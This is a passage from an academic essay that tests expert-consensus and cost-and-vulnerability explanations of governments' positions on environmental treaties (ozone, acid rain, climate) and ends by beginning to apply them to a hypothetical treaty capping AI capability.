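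Agreement on the damage means that scientists accept that a chemical destroys ozone, and roughly how much. Agreement on the substitutes means that specialists accept that users can manage without the chemical at a tolerable price. These require different experts, since atmospheric chemists can settle the damage but know little about crop diseases such as Verticillium wilt. The people on Haas's list for CFCs were mostly atmospheric scientists and officials, so their network was suited to judging the damage.

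The dispute over methyl bromide after 2003 was mainly about substitutes. In an article for E-International Relations, Gareau writes that the United States claimed the alternatives would hurt growers, while most of the experts thought them feasible. The extent of the damage to the ozone layer was not wholly settled, since scientists had cut their estimate by almost half in 1997, but even the lower figure was twice the threshold in American law.

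Experts largely agreed on the damage from methyl bromide, and the United States still resisted. This counts against Haas's account if the account requires agreement only on the damage, but is compatible with it if the account also requires agreement on the substitutes. Haas could reasonably take the second view, because he includes beliefs about which policies would relieve a problem among the things an epistemic community shares. But disagreement about substitutes is largely disagreement about abatement cost, which is half of the rival explanation. The cost may also cause the disagreement, because an industry with nothing else to sell has good reason to send experts who say that nothing else works. The comparison with CFCs cannot show whether the division among experts weakened the case for a ban or merely reflected the interests that opposed one.

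The American position over time is more informative than the contrast between chemicals.

| Decision | Agreement on the damage | Agreement on the substitutes | What the United States wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs, 1987 | Partial | Little; industry called a phase-out infeasible | Cuts of up to 95 per cent |
| Methyl bromide, 1992 | Broad | Committee had not yet reported | Phase-out by 2000 |
| Methyl bromide, 1997 | Broad | Committee divided two years earlier | An earlier phase-out than the one adopted |
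| Methyl bromide, 2003 | Broad | More evidence for alternatives, still in dispute | Large exemptions |

American support for controls was strong when experts knew least about substitutes, and it weakened as the evidence for alternatives grew. If disagreement about substitutes had been holding the government back, we would expect support to have started weak and strengthened with the evidence.

The threat of controls at home fits the sequence better. Until the late 1990s, American growers faced a ban under the Clean Air Act several years before their foreign competitors, much as CFC producers had faced the threat of court-ordered controls in 1987. An early international deadline would have protected the growers from this disadvantage. After the 1998 meeting of the parties, the United States moved its own deadline to 2005 to match the treaty. Delaying the treaty's deadline would no longer leave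 American growers alone in giving up the chemical, so they had good reason to ask for more delay.

This supports an interest-based explanation, though not conclusively. The administration also changed in 2001, and officials who favoured strict ozone rules may have lost influence then. Showing that would require tracing who drafted the American requests, as Haas did for CFCs. Gareau's observations of the international meetings cannot settle it.

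The European Union received the same expert advice and decided in 1999 to end its use of methyl bromide by 2005. It still had exemptions for about 700 tonnes for 2007, compared with over 5,000 for the United States. Access to the committee's findings cannot explain that gap. Lower costs in Europe could explain it, as could European officials' greater trust in the findings, but a fair test would need comparable estimates of what each side's growers stood to lose.

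## Acid rain in Europe and climate change: two harder tests

Researchers have comparable estimates of cost and damage for acid rain, which they lacked for methyl bromide. In 1987 researchers at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis published estimates of what it would cost each European country to cut its sulphur emissions, and ecologists estimated how much acid each country's soils and lakes could tolerate. For climate change there are many more countries to compare, but the estimates are much rougher. Both problems are harder for governments to solve than ozone depletion was, because economies depend far more on coal and oil than on ozone-depleting chemicals, and the damage often falls on countries other than those that cause it.

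### The 30 per cent protocol

Coal-fired power stations and smelters release sulphur dioxide, which turns into acid in the air and can travel up to 2,000 km. Limestone neutralises acid, but much of Scandinavia lies on other kinds of rock, and lakes there lost their fish. In the 1960s the Swedish soil scientist Svante Odén linked the damage to British emissions. According to Sprinz, up to 90 per cent of Norway's acid came from abroad, so closing its own power stations would hardly have helped, and it needed other countries to act.

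From 1983 the Nordic countries, Austria, Switzerland and West Germany called for a 30 per cent cut in sulphur emissions. They chose a figure large enough to matter but small enough to attract signatures, rather than deriving it from an ecological calculation.

The details of the 1985 protocol affected each country's costs. The option to count only sulphur that crossed borders helped very large countries such as the Soviet Union. The 1980 baseline was bad for Britain, which would get no credit for the considerable cuts it had made in the 1970s. Poland refused to sign because it was too poor to comply. East Germany signed but never passed the necessary laws.

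### Measuring damage and cost

Sprinz and Vaahtoranta found that their model explained the pushers' behaviour well. States in the other three classes mostly stayed passive on sulphur during the 1980s and early 1990s, although the model predicts different behaviour for each class.

Sprinz's dissertation shows how to measure the two factors. He measured damage by how far acid fallout exceeded each country's critical loads. A critical load is the exposure below which, as far as scientists know, pollution does no significant harm to a sensitive ecosystem. He measured cost by the Vienna institute's estimate of the yearly cost of a 30 per cent cut, as a share of national income. The estimate covered cleaner fuels and equipment that removes sulphur from smoke, but not energy saving, so it was probably too high for countries that wasted a lot of energy.

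He then estimated how both factors affected the odds that a country would sign:

log(odds of signing) = −1.14 + 0.81 × damage − 6.92 × cost

Damage is scored in steps, and cost is measured as a percentage of national income. Each step up in damage multiplies a country's odds of signing by 2.26, while each extra 0.1 per cent of national income in cost halves them, for example from four to one to two to one. One step of damage therefore offsets a cost of about 0.12 per cent of income.

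Across all 24 countries, the equation made 44 per cent fewer mistakes than assigning every country to the larger group. That is a respectable result, but the damage estimate behind it is shaky, because it passes only a lenient test of statistical significance and because Sprinz left Bulgaria out of the estimation for distorting the result. Bulgaria had signed although its costs were three times the average.

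The result also depends on which kind of damage one measures. Sprinz found a clear effect of damage but not of cost when he used the acidity of lakes and rivers, and the reverse when he used the value of lost timber. He ran a similar test on a 1988 declaration in which some governments promised to cut nitrogen oxides by 30 per cent. Cost again reduced support, but damage, measured by critical loads, made no difference. This test has a flaw, because nobody had invited Britain to sign the declaration, and officials from signatory countries suggested that it might have accepted.

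### What the passive states show

If draggers, intermediates and bystanders all keep quiet, the model in practice only separates pushers from everyone else. It can still help predict which governments will call for a treaty. But the Nordic countries also needed to know which of the others would follow, since much of the acid rain they received came from those countries.

Draggers may have been passive partly because there was no penalty for staying out of the sulphur protocol. They could decline to sign it, so they had no need to fight it. The ozone treaty threatened outsiders with a loss of trade, which gave reluctant governments a reason to come to the meetings and argue over the rules. The model includes the cost of joining a treaty but not the penalty for staying out, and that penalty may explain why draggers were more visible in the ozone negotiations than in the sulphur ones.

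Intermediates and bystanders also have weaker reasons to act either way, so a small consideration outside the model can determine what they do. The Soviet Union backed the sulphur talks partly because it wanted cordial relations with NATO countries during the dispute over nuclear missiles in Europe. No one could have inferred that motive from dying lakes or the price of smoke-cleaning equipment.

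Domestic industry may be part of what the model lacks. Sprinz questioned experts in nine European countries about the political influence of polluting industries and of firms that sold pollution-control equipment. In all nine, the government had signed the sulphur protocol if the equipment makers were relatively strong and refused if the polluters dominated. But he interviewed the experts in 1990 and 1991, at least five years after the signing. They already knew what their governments had decided, and this may have affected whom they remembered as powerful.

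West Germany is the best-known case of a country changing its position. Sprinz and Wahl's *Reversing Course* attributes the change to surveys of dying forests and the electoral success of the Green Party. At the time, scientists could not prove that air pollution was killing the forests.

The expert-network account also has some difficulty explaining acid rain policy. In Britain the environment department, a parliamentary committee and some scientists wanted the government to commit to larger cuts, but Margaret Thatcher decided on a cautious policy. Controlling a ministry was evidently not enough when the prime minister made the decision herself. Haas could answer that British experts had not reached consensual knowledge, since the government still disputed whether British power stations were to blame for the Scandinavian damage. The Netherlands is harder to explain this way, because it committed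 to the 30 per cent cut before starting its research programme on acid rain.

### Rowlands and Kawashima on climate

The first tests on climate change date from the 1990s. Sprinz and Vaahtoranta summarise one by Rowlands (1995), who rated 24 countries. He measured vulnerability by the expected effects of rising seas and changes in agriculture. He took abatement costs from three earlier studies and filled the gaps with each country's projected energy needs and its potential to switch fuels. He expected pushers to work for an agreement, draggers to resist one and intermediates to be passive. Eleven of the 24 countries behaved as predicted.

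Random guessing among three equally common responses would get about eight right. Eleven is better, but with so few countries the difference could easily be luck. Rowlands thought the model might still be helpful and suggested linking it to a fuller account of domestic politics.

Kawashima (1997) interviewed experts in five rich countries about how their governments had set their carbon dioxide policies. She classed the Netherlands and Germany as leaders, Britain and Japan as followers, and the United States as the only laggard. People in every country except the United States expressed concern about the ecological effects of climate change, while the Americans stressed the high cost of reducing emissions. Sprinz and Vaahtoranta count this as support for their interest-based explanation.

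This finding fits the model, but people tend to give reasons that suit what their government is already doing. An official from a country that resists cuts is more likely to mention cost, whatever first led the government to resist. Kawashima's other findings fit the model less well. In the Netherlands, Germany and Japan, interviewees said that political leaders had pushed for cuts regardless of cost or the scientific evidence of harm. Britain was under pressure from its European partners, and Japan wanted an active international role. Haas's account also doesn't easily explain leaders who push for cuts whatever scientists report.

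### Schuster's test of the Paris pledges

*Explaining the Negotiating Positions of Countries Within the Paris Agreement* (Schuster, 2018), an undergraduate thesis, covers far more countries. Under the 2015 Paris Agreement, each government decides for itself how much to cut emissions and submits a pledge. The thesis compares the pledges of 116 countries with the model's predictions.

Schuster measured vulnerability with a University of Notre Dame index that covers food, water, health and other risks, and cost with carbon dioxide emissions relative to national income. He then calculated, in tonnes per person, how far each country's pledge exceeded or fell short of its fair share of the global effort, given its emissions since 1850. He classed the quarter of countries with the weakest pledges as draggers, the next quarter as bystanders, the next as intermediates, and the quarter with the strongest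 pledges as pushers.

The model put 37 countries, or 32 per cent, in the right class. Rearranging the thesis's counts shows where the others went.

| Predicted class | Pledged as dragger | Pledged as bystander | Pledged as intermediate | Pledged as pusher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dragger (34) | 11 | 10 | 7 | 6 |
| Bystander (38) | 16 | 7 | 1 | 14 |
| Intermediate (21) | 1 | 6 | 12 | 2 |
| Pusher (23) | 1 | 6 | 9 | 7 |

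Chance would give 29 correct predictions, because each of the four observed classes holds a quarter of the countries. Shuffling the countries at random would produce 37 or more correct predictions about one time in twenty. Schuster also stresses that 68 per cent of the predictions were right or one class away, but random guesses would come that close about 63 per cent of the time, because the two middle classes have a neighbour on each side. This way of counting also requires ranking intermediates above bystanders, which the model does not justify.

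The middle categories again produced odd results, though not the same ones as for acid rain. Of the 38 countries the model predicted would be bystanders, 30 made pledges that placed them at one extreme or the other. The model was most accurate for intermediates, and only 7 of the 23 countries it predicted would be pushers made pledges that fit that category.

The way the thesis measures pledges probably explains much of this. A poor country that emits very little per person can hardly miss or beat its fair share by many tonnes, so it ends up near the middle, and many of the most vulnerable countries are poor. Rich countries have more room to miss or beat their share, and those with low vulnerability and low emissions for their income were the predicted bystanders. Small island states demand a great deal from others but have almost no emissions of their own to cut, so their pledges reveal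 little about their position in the negotiations.

The thesis also found that governments took stronger positions than the model predicted, and suggests that international norms may have encouraged them to. This does not follow from the data, because the model predicted 23 pushers, while dividing the pledges into quarters guarantees 29, whatever the governments promised.

Vulnerability predicted the strength of a pledge better than cost did. Taken alone, it put countries in the correct half 61 to 68 per cent of the time, compared with 51 per cent for cost, which is about chance. Sprinz had found nearly the opposite for acid rain. The difference may come from the measures, because a country with high emissions for its income does not necessarily have high abatement costs. An economy that burns coal wastefully may have many cheap ways to cut emissions. China, Kazakhstan and South Africa were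 all predicted to be draggers, but their pledges counted as strong.

Schuster reviews two published studies that give reason to doubt that vulnerability explains much. Tubi and colleagues (2012) found that vulnerability was an unreliable guide to countries' climate policies and thought institutions and government were a better one. Bättig and Bernauer (2009) found that expected climate damage had little effect on political commitment. They also found that democracies made stronger commitments than other states, but that the evidence on actual emissions was less clear.

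The climate tests therefore give the cost-and-vulnerability account only modest support. The model is usually more accurate than guessing, but by a small margin, and the researchers disagree about which of its two factors makes it more accurate.

### Agreement on the cause and disagreement on the remedy

The expert-network account ought to work well for climate change, because few problems have had so many experts working together for so long. In 1988 UNEP and the World Meteorological Organization founded the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) to review published research on the climate, the effects of warming and possible policies. Grundmann says its founders copied the joint ozone assessments, in which scientists had replaced several competing reports with one. The founders expected governments to find it easier to act once scientists agreed.

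Governments failed to reach an agreement at the climate talks in The Hague in November 2000, even though most of them accepted that people were warming the planet and that governments had to act. Three years earlier, in the Kyoto Protocol, industrial countries had promised to cut their emissions by about 5 per cent from 1990 levels. The United States, Canada, Australia and Japan now wanted to meet much of this promise by trading emission permits and counting the carbon that forests absorb. The European Union called these methods loopholes. Both sides had the same science, but they could not use it to settle how much a forest should count towards a national target.

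This resembles the later dispute over methyl bromide, where experts accepted that the chemical did damage but still argued about the substitutes. Climate change involved even more disagreements, including over who should pay and how much of their cuts countries could make abroad. Scientists working with the IPCC said that stabilising the climate would require cutting carbon dioxide emissions by more than 60 per cent. A government could accept that finding and still think it could afford to cut emissions by only 5 per cent.

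Grundmann argues that the consensus made action harder. In the ozone dispute, scientists such as Rowland publicly demanded a ban when many colleagues thought them extreme. Some climate scientists also spoke out in the 1980s, most famously James Hansen, who told the US Senate during the heat wave of 1988 that people were changing the climate. After the IPCC began its work, such campaigning largely stopped. In 1999, when part of a draft report leaked, two IPCC leaders told authors to answer journalists' questions about another draft with "no comment". Sceptics, some of them funded by fuel companies, had no such rule and often appeared in the newspapers.

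On this view, the United States lacked public concern because it had no vocal scientists to create it. Grundmann supports the argument with counts of newspaper reports, which show more attention in Germany than in the United States around most of the big climate meetings. But in the month around the Kyoto meeting, the *New York Times* ran 53 major reports on the greenhouse effect, the *Frankfurter Allgemeine* 50 and the *Financial Times* 55. Readers of a leading American newspaper therefore heard about the problem about as often as German and British readers did, and the United States still didn't ratify the treaty. Germany also hosted two of the other meetings, which would have increased coverage there in any case.

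Cost explains more of the gap between Europe and the United States than Grundmann allows. He rejects the idea that climate change was too big and expensive to solve, and points to Europe's progress in replacing fossil fuels. Yet he notes that Britain and Germany made most of their cuts by luck, as Britain closed coal mines and East German industry collapsed after reunification. Both governments could promise reductions that had already begun for other reasons. The United States had no comparable reductions under way, and its emissions per person were almost five times the world average.

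### Is the IPCC an epistemic community?

Grundmann calls the IPCC an epistemic community and treats its failure to unite governments as evidence against Haas. Haas's definition allows the reply that governments control the panel too closely for it to be the kind of network he describes. Governments nominate scientists to it and negotiate the wording of the summaries that ministers read. Haas also expects an epistemic community to have a policy aim as well as shared causal beliefs, but the IPCC was designed not to promote one and avoids recommending particular policies so that it will look impartial.

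The reply is fair on the question of definition. A climate scientist who helps write an IPCC chapter may have firm views on coal power, but the panel gives her no authority to pursue them in a ministry. The panel's founders copied the joint scientific report from the ozone case, but they did not include officials like those who had fought for that report's conclusions inside the American government.

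But if every successful group of experts counts as an epistemic community and every unsuccessful one is found to have been under government control, no failure can be evidence against Haas's account. To avoid this, a researcher would have to judge a group's independence before knowing whether it succeeded. The researcher could check who chooses the members, who approves the text and whether the group may recommend a policy. This test gives mixed results for the Montreal Protocol. The protocol's assessment panels also worked for governments, and its methyl bromide committee changed its advice after governments rewrote the committee's instructions. Government control is therefore a matter of degree, and it was present in the treaty that Haas's account explains best.

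The reply also omits climate scientists outside the panel. Many worked in the United States, including Hansen at NASA, and during the 1990s the administration was receptive to them. President Clinton called the science "clear and compelling" in 1997. But the Senate had made clear before Kyoto that it would reject binding cuts, and he never submitted the protocol for its approval. His chief negotiator in The Hague, Frank Loy, said that "nations can only negotiate abroad what they believe they can ratify at home". Haas describes experts who gain influence over ministers and officials. A treaty that needs two-thirds of the Senate also needs the votes of politicians who answer to coal miners and car workers, and experts do not gain authority over those politicians by holding posts in an environmental agency.

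### The American reversals

American climate policy has changed direction with almost every change of party in the White House.

| Year | President | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | George H. W. Bush | Signs the UN climate convention, which sets no binding targets; the Senate approves it |
| 1997–1998 | Bill Clinton | Accepts and signs the Kyoto Protocol but doesn't send it to the Senate |
| 2001 | George W. Bush | Rejects the Kyoto Protocol |
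| 2016 | Barack Obama | Joins the Paris Agreement without a Senate vote |
| 2017 | Donald Trump | Announces withdrawal, which takes effect in November 2020 |
| 2021 | Joe Biden | Rejoins |
| January 2025 | Donald Trump | Orders withdrawal again, with effect from January 2026 |

Trump's order of January 2025 to withdraw the United States from the Paris Agreement is close to a natural experiment. He signed it on his first day in office, before there had been any change in the country's exposure to rising seas, the cost of replacing its power stations or the views of climate scientists.

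The original cost-and-vulnerability account can't explain such a sudden change. Long-term trends in cost don't help much either, because they don't reverse every four or eight years. Solar panels, wind turbines and batteries became far cheaper between 2001 and 2025, which should have made the United States steadily keener on a treaty. Its oil and gas output also grew enormously, which gave it more to lose.

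Sprinz and Vaahtoranta's later version, in which governments respond to perceived vulnerability, does better, since Trump considered the danger smaller than Biden did. Following Prittwitz, one could also say that a Republican president gives more weight to oil and coal producers, while a Democratic one gives more to the victims of pollution and the makers of solar panels. Both explanations are plausible, but in each the election explains the change, so a researcher would have to know who won before classifying the United States.

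The collapse of support for the treaty under a government hostile to the experts doesn't show that Haas has the better explanation. Trump had promised during the campaign to withdraw, and he signed the order before his administration had time to remove many scientists from their posts. The experts' loss of influence and the withdrawal both followed from the election, so we can't say the first caused the second. The case also contradicts Haas's expectation that experts with official posts keep their influence until a crisis discredits them. American climate scientists had worked in federal agencies for decades, and no scientific failure preceded the order.

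Kawashima's interviewees come closer to explaining it when they describe leaders who pushed for cuts regardless of the evidence or the cost. Leaders can presumably oppose cuts regardless of both, too. In a country where the two main parties disagree about climate change, the president's party is a better guide to the national position than the science or the price of solar panels.

Obama accepted the Paris Agreement on his own authority because the Senate would almost certainly have refused to approve it. This made the agreement easier to leave, since his successors could leave and rejoin by the same route. A Senate vote might have made the commitment more durable, but would not have guaranteed that it lasted. In January 2026, the month the withdrawal from Paris took effect, Trump also ordered the United States to leave the IPCC and the 1992 climate convention, which the Senate had approved.

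## What comparisons across many treaties show

Each test so far has dealt with one environmental problem, where a government may have unusual reasons for its position. The Soviet Union, for instance, supported the sulphur talks partly to improve relations with NATO countries. Such reasons should matter less when researchers compare many treaties.

Roberts, Parks and Vásquez (2004), in *Who Ratifies Environmental Treaties and Why?*, made one of the widest comparisons. They recorded which of 22 environmental agreements, from the whaling convention of 1946 to the desertification convention of 1994, each of 192 states had ratified by April 1999. Ecological vulnerability explained almost nothing about who ratified, which appears to count against Sprinz and Vaahtoranta's account. A narrow export base, meaning dependence on selling a few products abroad, seemed to explain a great deal.

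### Twenty-two treaties and 192 states

Roberts and his co-authors combined each state's ratifications into an index and tried to predict it from six measures.

| Measure | What it stands for | Effect on ratification |
|---|---|---|
| Number of non-governmental organisations (NGOs) of any kind | Pressure from citizens | 0.98 |
| Narrow export base | An economy shaped by colonial rule | 0.30 |
| Voice and accountability | Democratic government | 0.15 |
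| Condition of the country's ecosystems | Ecological vulnerability | −0.04 |
| Natural capital, such as forests and species | Pressure from powerful states | 0.00 |
| Memberships of international environmental NGOs | The spread of global environmental values | 0.00 |

Each effect is the change in the index, in standard deviations, when a measure rises by one standard deviation and the other five stay the same. The last three are too small to distinguish from zero. Together the six measures account for about three-quarters of the variation in the index.

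The figure for exports seems to have the wrong sign, since it implies that dependence on a few exports makes a country ratify more. But it compares countries with equally many NGOs and equally democratic governments, and countries with narrow exports usually have fewer NGOs and less democracy. To include these indirect effects, Roberts and his co-authors multiplied the effects along each route from exports to ratification:

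- through NGOs: −0.633 × 0.980 = −0.62
- through democracy and then NGOs: −0.543 × 0.300 × 0.980 = −0.16
- through democracy alone: −0.543 × 0.145 = −0.08
- through the condition of ecosystems: 0.461 × −0.042 = −0.02

Adding the direct effect of 0.30 gives a total of −0.58. (The article prints −0.59 because of a small error in one of the products.) The article traces this effect to colonial powers, which built economies around extracting raw materials and left behind powerful exporters, weak governments and few independent organisations. Commodity prices also swing sharply, so these governments are often short of money and may not even be able to send staff to the meetings where treaties are drafted.

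Roberts and colleagues overstate their result when they conclude that the export base explains nearly six-tenths of a country's propensity to ratify. Their figure of −0.58 is an effect size, and the share of variation explained is its square, or about a third. This is still a lot for a single economic measure, but the study doesn't control for national income. Rich countries tend to have more NGOs, more varied exports and larger foreign ministries, so wealth could produce much of this pattern. The figures for exports and NGOs also date from 2000, after the ratifications they are supposed to explain.

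The choice of treaties is also a problem. Roberts and his co-authors say they left out regional agreements so that every state had the chance to join, yet their list includes the Barcelona Convention for the Mediterranean and the 1979 convention on air pollution in Europe and North America. A country like Bolivia could hardly have joined either, so European states score higher partly because of their location.

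### What the result means for the two accounts

The vulnerability index combines 51 indicators covering land, water, air and species. It describes the general state of a country's environment, whereas Sprinz and Vaahtoranta's model concerns the damage from one problem. A country with badly eroded soil has no special reason to ratify a treaty on whaling or ozone. Averaging over 22 treaties could easily hide an effect that is strong in some of them.

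It is unclear which way the index runs. Roberts and his co-authors state that a high score means a poor environment, and they expected countries with poor environments to ratify more treaties. They report that the simple correlation of −0.41 is in the expected direction, but by their description of the index, it means these countries ratified fewer. They may have misdescribed the scale. I would not put much weight on the finding about vulnerability until someone has checked this.

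The study also has no measure of abatement cost, the other half of the model. The export measure may partly reflect it, since Roberts and his co-authors expect exporters of raw materials to resist environmental rules that would cut into their business. If so, some of what they attribute to colonial history is ordinary industry resistance to the cost of regulation.

Ratification is also a poor guide to what a government wanted in the negotiations. An index of ratifications gives full credit to a dragger that joins a treaty and none to a pusher that stays out. In their 2002 article, Sprinz and Vaahtoranta extended the model to what states do after the negotiations. They expect a dragger that has signed a treaty, perhaps to get money from other countries or a say in later agreements, to comply little or not at all. They expect a pusher that has refused to sign, perhaps because the rules were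 too weak for voters at home, to follow most of them anyway.

Small islands illustrate the problem. By the study's count, Tuvalu had ratified 3 of the 22 treaties and Britain 15. But low-lying island states such as Tuvalu have been among the keenest supporters of action on climate change. They have few diplomats and no reason to join most of the other treaties.

The expert-network account does not get a proper test either. The closest measure is membership of international environmental NGOs, which some sociologists use to trace how scientists and campaigners spread environmental values. These memberships correlate strongly with ratification, at 0.77, but even more strongly with the total number of NGOs, at 0.88. A regression can hardly separate the effects of two measures so closely correlated, so the zero in the table does not show that such networks have no effect. Haas's claim is also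 about experts with posts in government, and nobody counted them.

The index measures a state's general readiness to join treaties, and it accounts for only about 21 per cent of the variation in which states ratified which treaties. Haas, Sprinz and Vaahtoranta mainly want to know why a government accepts one treaty and resists another, and the index leaves out most of the variation relevant to that question.

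The study is most useful for showing how much may depend on a state's capacity to take part at all. A government can believe the scientists and stand to gain from a treaty, yet fail to ratify it because hardly any of its officials have time to work on it. Neither the epistemic-community explanation nor the state-interest explanation covers this. Roberts and his co-authors advise building development aid into environmental treaties, which resembles what governments had already done for ozone with the Multilateral Fund.

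### Problems without a treaty

A list of ratifications also leaves out every problem without a treaty. Experts may have agreed just as firmly about problems on which governments then did nothing, so even if they agreed before each successful treaty, that would not show that their agreement caused it.

*Science and International Environmental Policy* (Dimitrov 2006) compares successful attempts to create treaties with failed ones. It covers ozone depletion and cross-border air pollution, where governments created lasting rules, and international forest negotiations and coral reef management, where they did not. The comparison raises the question of which kind of knowledge governments need, because scientists may know a problem's extent, its causes or its cross-border consequences without knowing the other two.

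Forests are an example of why the difference could matter. A government may know how much forest another country has lost and whether farmers or loggers cleared it, but not how the loss will affect its own people. By contrast, it was clear how ozone depletion and acid rain would affect a country's own people.

Both accounts give a reason to expect knowledge of cross-border consequences to matter most. A government can use it to judge what it would gain from other countries' promises, and experts who can supply it can advise on the national interest. But forests store carbon and shelter species that people elsewhere value, so their loss has effects abroad too. Forests may differ from ozone in that these effects are harder to trace and price, or simply in that countries with large forests would have to give up more income. A comparison of four problems can't easily separate these explanations.

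Larger datasets could help control for the many influences on a regime. *The Study of International Regimes* (Levy, Young and Zurn, 1995) set out the groundwork for a database of many regimes, a project of the same institute in Austria that had estimated the cost of cutting sulphur. Its researchers thought that single cases and small samples left too many other influences uncontrolled. They planned to have specialists code each regime's formation, operation and effects in a common format.

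Levy and colleagues also distinguish between kinds of regime that a count of ratifications would treat alike. In a "dead letter" regime, states have written rules that they do not expect one another to follow, as with the many truces in Bosnia. Joining such a regime reveals very little about a state's interests. In a "classic" regime, such as those created by the ozone treaties, states refer to the rules regularly and mostly obey them.

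Coding by specialists has the same weakness as Sprinz's interviews on acid rain, since the specialists already know which treaties succeeded. The database was also meant mainly to explain whether regimes work, not why governments wanted them. Even whether they work remained an open question for a long time. Young (2011), in *Effectiveness of international environmental regimes*, reported substantial differences of opinion about how far these regimes solve the problems that led to their creation.

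### How united the experts are

Scholars often cite the expert-network account but have run few systematic tests of it. Dunlop (2011), in *Epistemic Communities*, found 638 works in 54 disciplines that cited Haas's 1992 introduction. Few checked whether the experts met Haas's definition of an epistemic community, and most used the term loosely for any group of experts who advise a government. Most of these works provide no evidence that the account is correct.

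In *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, Cross (2013) criticizes researchers for mostly studying single cases, usually of scientists, and for treating an epistemic community as something that either exists or doesn't. She thinks they should ask how strong a community is. She hypothesizes that more internally cohesive communities are more likely to have a large influence on policy.

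This hypothesis fits the contrast between the united network behind the CFC controls and the divided committee on methyl bromide, though the cost of giving up methyl bromide may have caused that division. To test the hypothesis, a researcher would need to compare expert groups that differ in cohesion but face similar costs, and measure their cohesion before knowing which groups succeeded.

When experts within each country are more united, their governments can also disagree more. Dunlop studied growth hormones for cattle and a drug that increases cows' milk production. Experts in the European Union and the United States interpreted the same evidence differently, and each side's interpretation justified its own policy. If each group had been more united, the gap between the two governments would probably have been wider. She also cites a survey of nuclear scientists in which their politics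 and nationality affected the policies they preferred, so experts who agree on the facts may still disagree about what governments should do.

Two of the cases that Cross reviews come from outside environmental policy. In trade talks, experts persuaded governments that opening their markets in services, such as banking, would benefit everyone. Once governments were convinced, the experts' influence faded. Haas expects such influence to last, but its fading here is hardly a failure. The other case is the 1972 treaty limiting defences against ballistic missiles, where the experts who shaped international policy were all American. A united group with access to one powerful government apparently did not need members in other countries.

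James Sebenius raised a different objection in the same journal issue as Haas's introduction. Dunlop explains that Haas treats policymaking under uncertainty mainly as learning, whereas Sebenius thinks experts must also bargain. People who already share the experts' view form a "natural coalition". To get a policy adopted, the experts have to expand this into a "winning coalition", usually by bringing in people who don't share their view and want something in return.

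The ozone treaties contain such deals, including the compromise on a 50 per cent cut in CFCs and perhaps the exemptions for methyl bromide. If Sebenius is right, a treaty that experts wanted is not proof that the experts persuaded the governments that signed it, since some governments may have signed because they liked the terms.

### Putting the two accounts together

Sprinz and Vaahtoranta accepted in 2002 that new science can change a government's perception of its vulnerability and of abatement costs. A government may therefore also change its position after learning that a remedy is cheaper than it thought. They still regard explanations based only on science or public concern as insufficient, because these leave out the state's interests.

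This concession makes it possible to combine the accounts in one rule. It is a simplification that neither Haas nor Sprinz and Vaahtoranta propose. A government supports a treaty when

pD > C

where D is the damage the treaty would prevent for that country if the scientists' claim is true, p is the government's confidence in the claim, from 0 to 1, and C is the cost of the treaty to the country. D and C come from the cost-and-vulnerability account. Experts matter mainly through p.

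Suppose that a treaty would spare a government damage (D) of 10 if the experts' claim is true, and that joining has a cost (C) of 4. A government with a confidence of 0.2 in the claim expects a benefit of 2, which is less than the cost, so it refuses. If experts raise its confidence to 0.6, the expected benefit is 6 and it agrees. If the cost is 12 instead, even a government that is certain of the claim expects a benefit of only 10, so no evidence for the claim would make it agree.

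Dividing C by D gives the confidence a government needs.

| D | C | Confidence needed | Position at p = 0.2 | Position at p = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | More than 0.1 | Supports | Supports |
| 10 | 4 | More than 0.4 | Refuses | Supports |
| 10 | 8 | More than 0.8 | Refuses | Refuses |
| 10 | 12 | Impossible | Refuses | Refuses |

The same scientific report, believed to the same degree, changes the position of only one of these four governments. The first was already in favour, and the last two would refuse with or without it. A researcher who counted how many governments changed position after a report could therefore conclude that science has little effect, when most of them were too far from switching for the report to change their decision.

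Other kinds of evidence can change the fourth government's position. If a new study raised the damage estimate from 10 to 25, a confidence of 0.6 would give an expected benefit of 15, which exceeds the cost of 12. The government's position would also change if an engineer found a way to cut the cost to 5, even if the damage estimate stayed at 10. It therefore matters which experts a government listens to, because atmospheric chemists can change its estimates of p and D, but evidence about C usually has to come from engineers.

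We can also add the two terms from the choice that China and India faced over ozone, which were money from a fund (F) and the trade a country would lose by staying out (T):

pD + F + T > C

With D at 10 and C at 12, a government needs more than 10 from the fund and the trade rules together if its confidence is 0.2, and more than 6 if its confidence is 0.6. The evidence alone can't win this government's support, but it reduces how much the fund and the trade rules must provide. Persuasion and side payments can work together, so a treaty that needed both is poor evidence for choosing between Haas and his critics.

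The rule omits many factors, including domestic politics. It gives each country a single D, C and p, although a government's departments may disagree, as they did in Washington over CFCs. A change of president can abruptly change all three values. In Algeria and Egypt, the p that mattered was an environment agency's.

The formula also leaves out bargaining, apart from the payments and trade penalties. The damage a treaty prevents depends on who else joins it, so a government may have to guess what others will do before it can estimate D. A government that would gain from the treaty as it stands may still refuse in the hope of being paid to accept. Negotiators usually argue over how strict the rules should be, but the formula covers only whether a government accepts or refuses.

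*Interests, Power, Knowledge* (Hasenclever, Mayer and Rittberger 1996) divides explanations of international regimes into the three schools named in its title. The formula is mostly about interests and knowledge, and power enters only through T. The formula also assumes that a government can ratify and carry out whatever it supports, but the poorer states in the 22-treaty study may often have been unable to do so.

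Multiplying p by D also treats risk crudely, because it makes a 60 per cent chance of losing 10 equivalent to a certain loss of 6. A cautious government might pay more than 6 to avoid that risk, especially if the damage would be permanent. A government facing an election next year might pay much less, because it bears the cost now and the damage comes decades later.

The rule can also explain any decision after the fact. If a government refuses a treaty, someone can always say that its confidence must have been low. A fair test needs estimates of all three numbers from before the decision, and p is the hardest to get. Ministers' public statements about the science are unreliable, since a government that dislikes a treaty's cost has good reason to claim that it doubts the evidence. Private memos and interviews are better sources.

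## Artificial intelligence: who is exposed, who pays and what experts agree on

No treaty yet limits how capable companies may make artificial intelligence (AI), so researchers can still estimate the damage, the cost and each government's confidence in the experts before governments decide. Researchers could seldom do this for CFCs or sulphur. The estimates will be rough, because AI has nothing like the critical loads that ecologists worked out for acid rain.

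A cost estimate also has to be for a specific treaty. Sprinz estimated the cost of a 30 per cent cut in sulphur emissions. I will use an invented treaty, which I will call the cap. Under the cap, each state would forbid its companies to train AI models more capable than the best existing ones until independent tests showed that people could control them. Existing models would stay in use.

### Exposure and cost

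For artificial intelligence, the equivalent of ecological vulnerability is exposure, which is a state's share of the harm that the cap would prevent. Three kinds of harm matter.

- *Misuse:* criminals or hostile groups use AI for fraud, cyberattacks or weapons.
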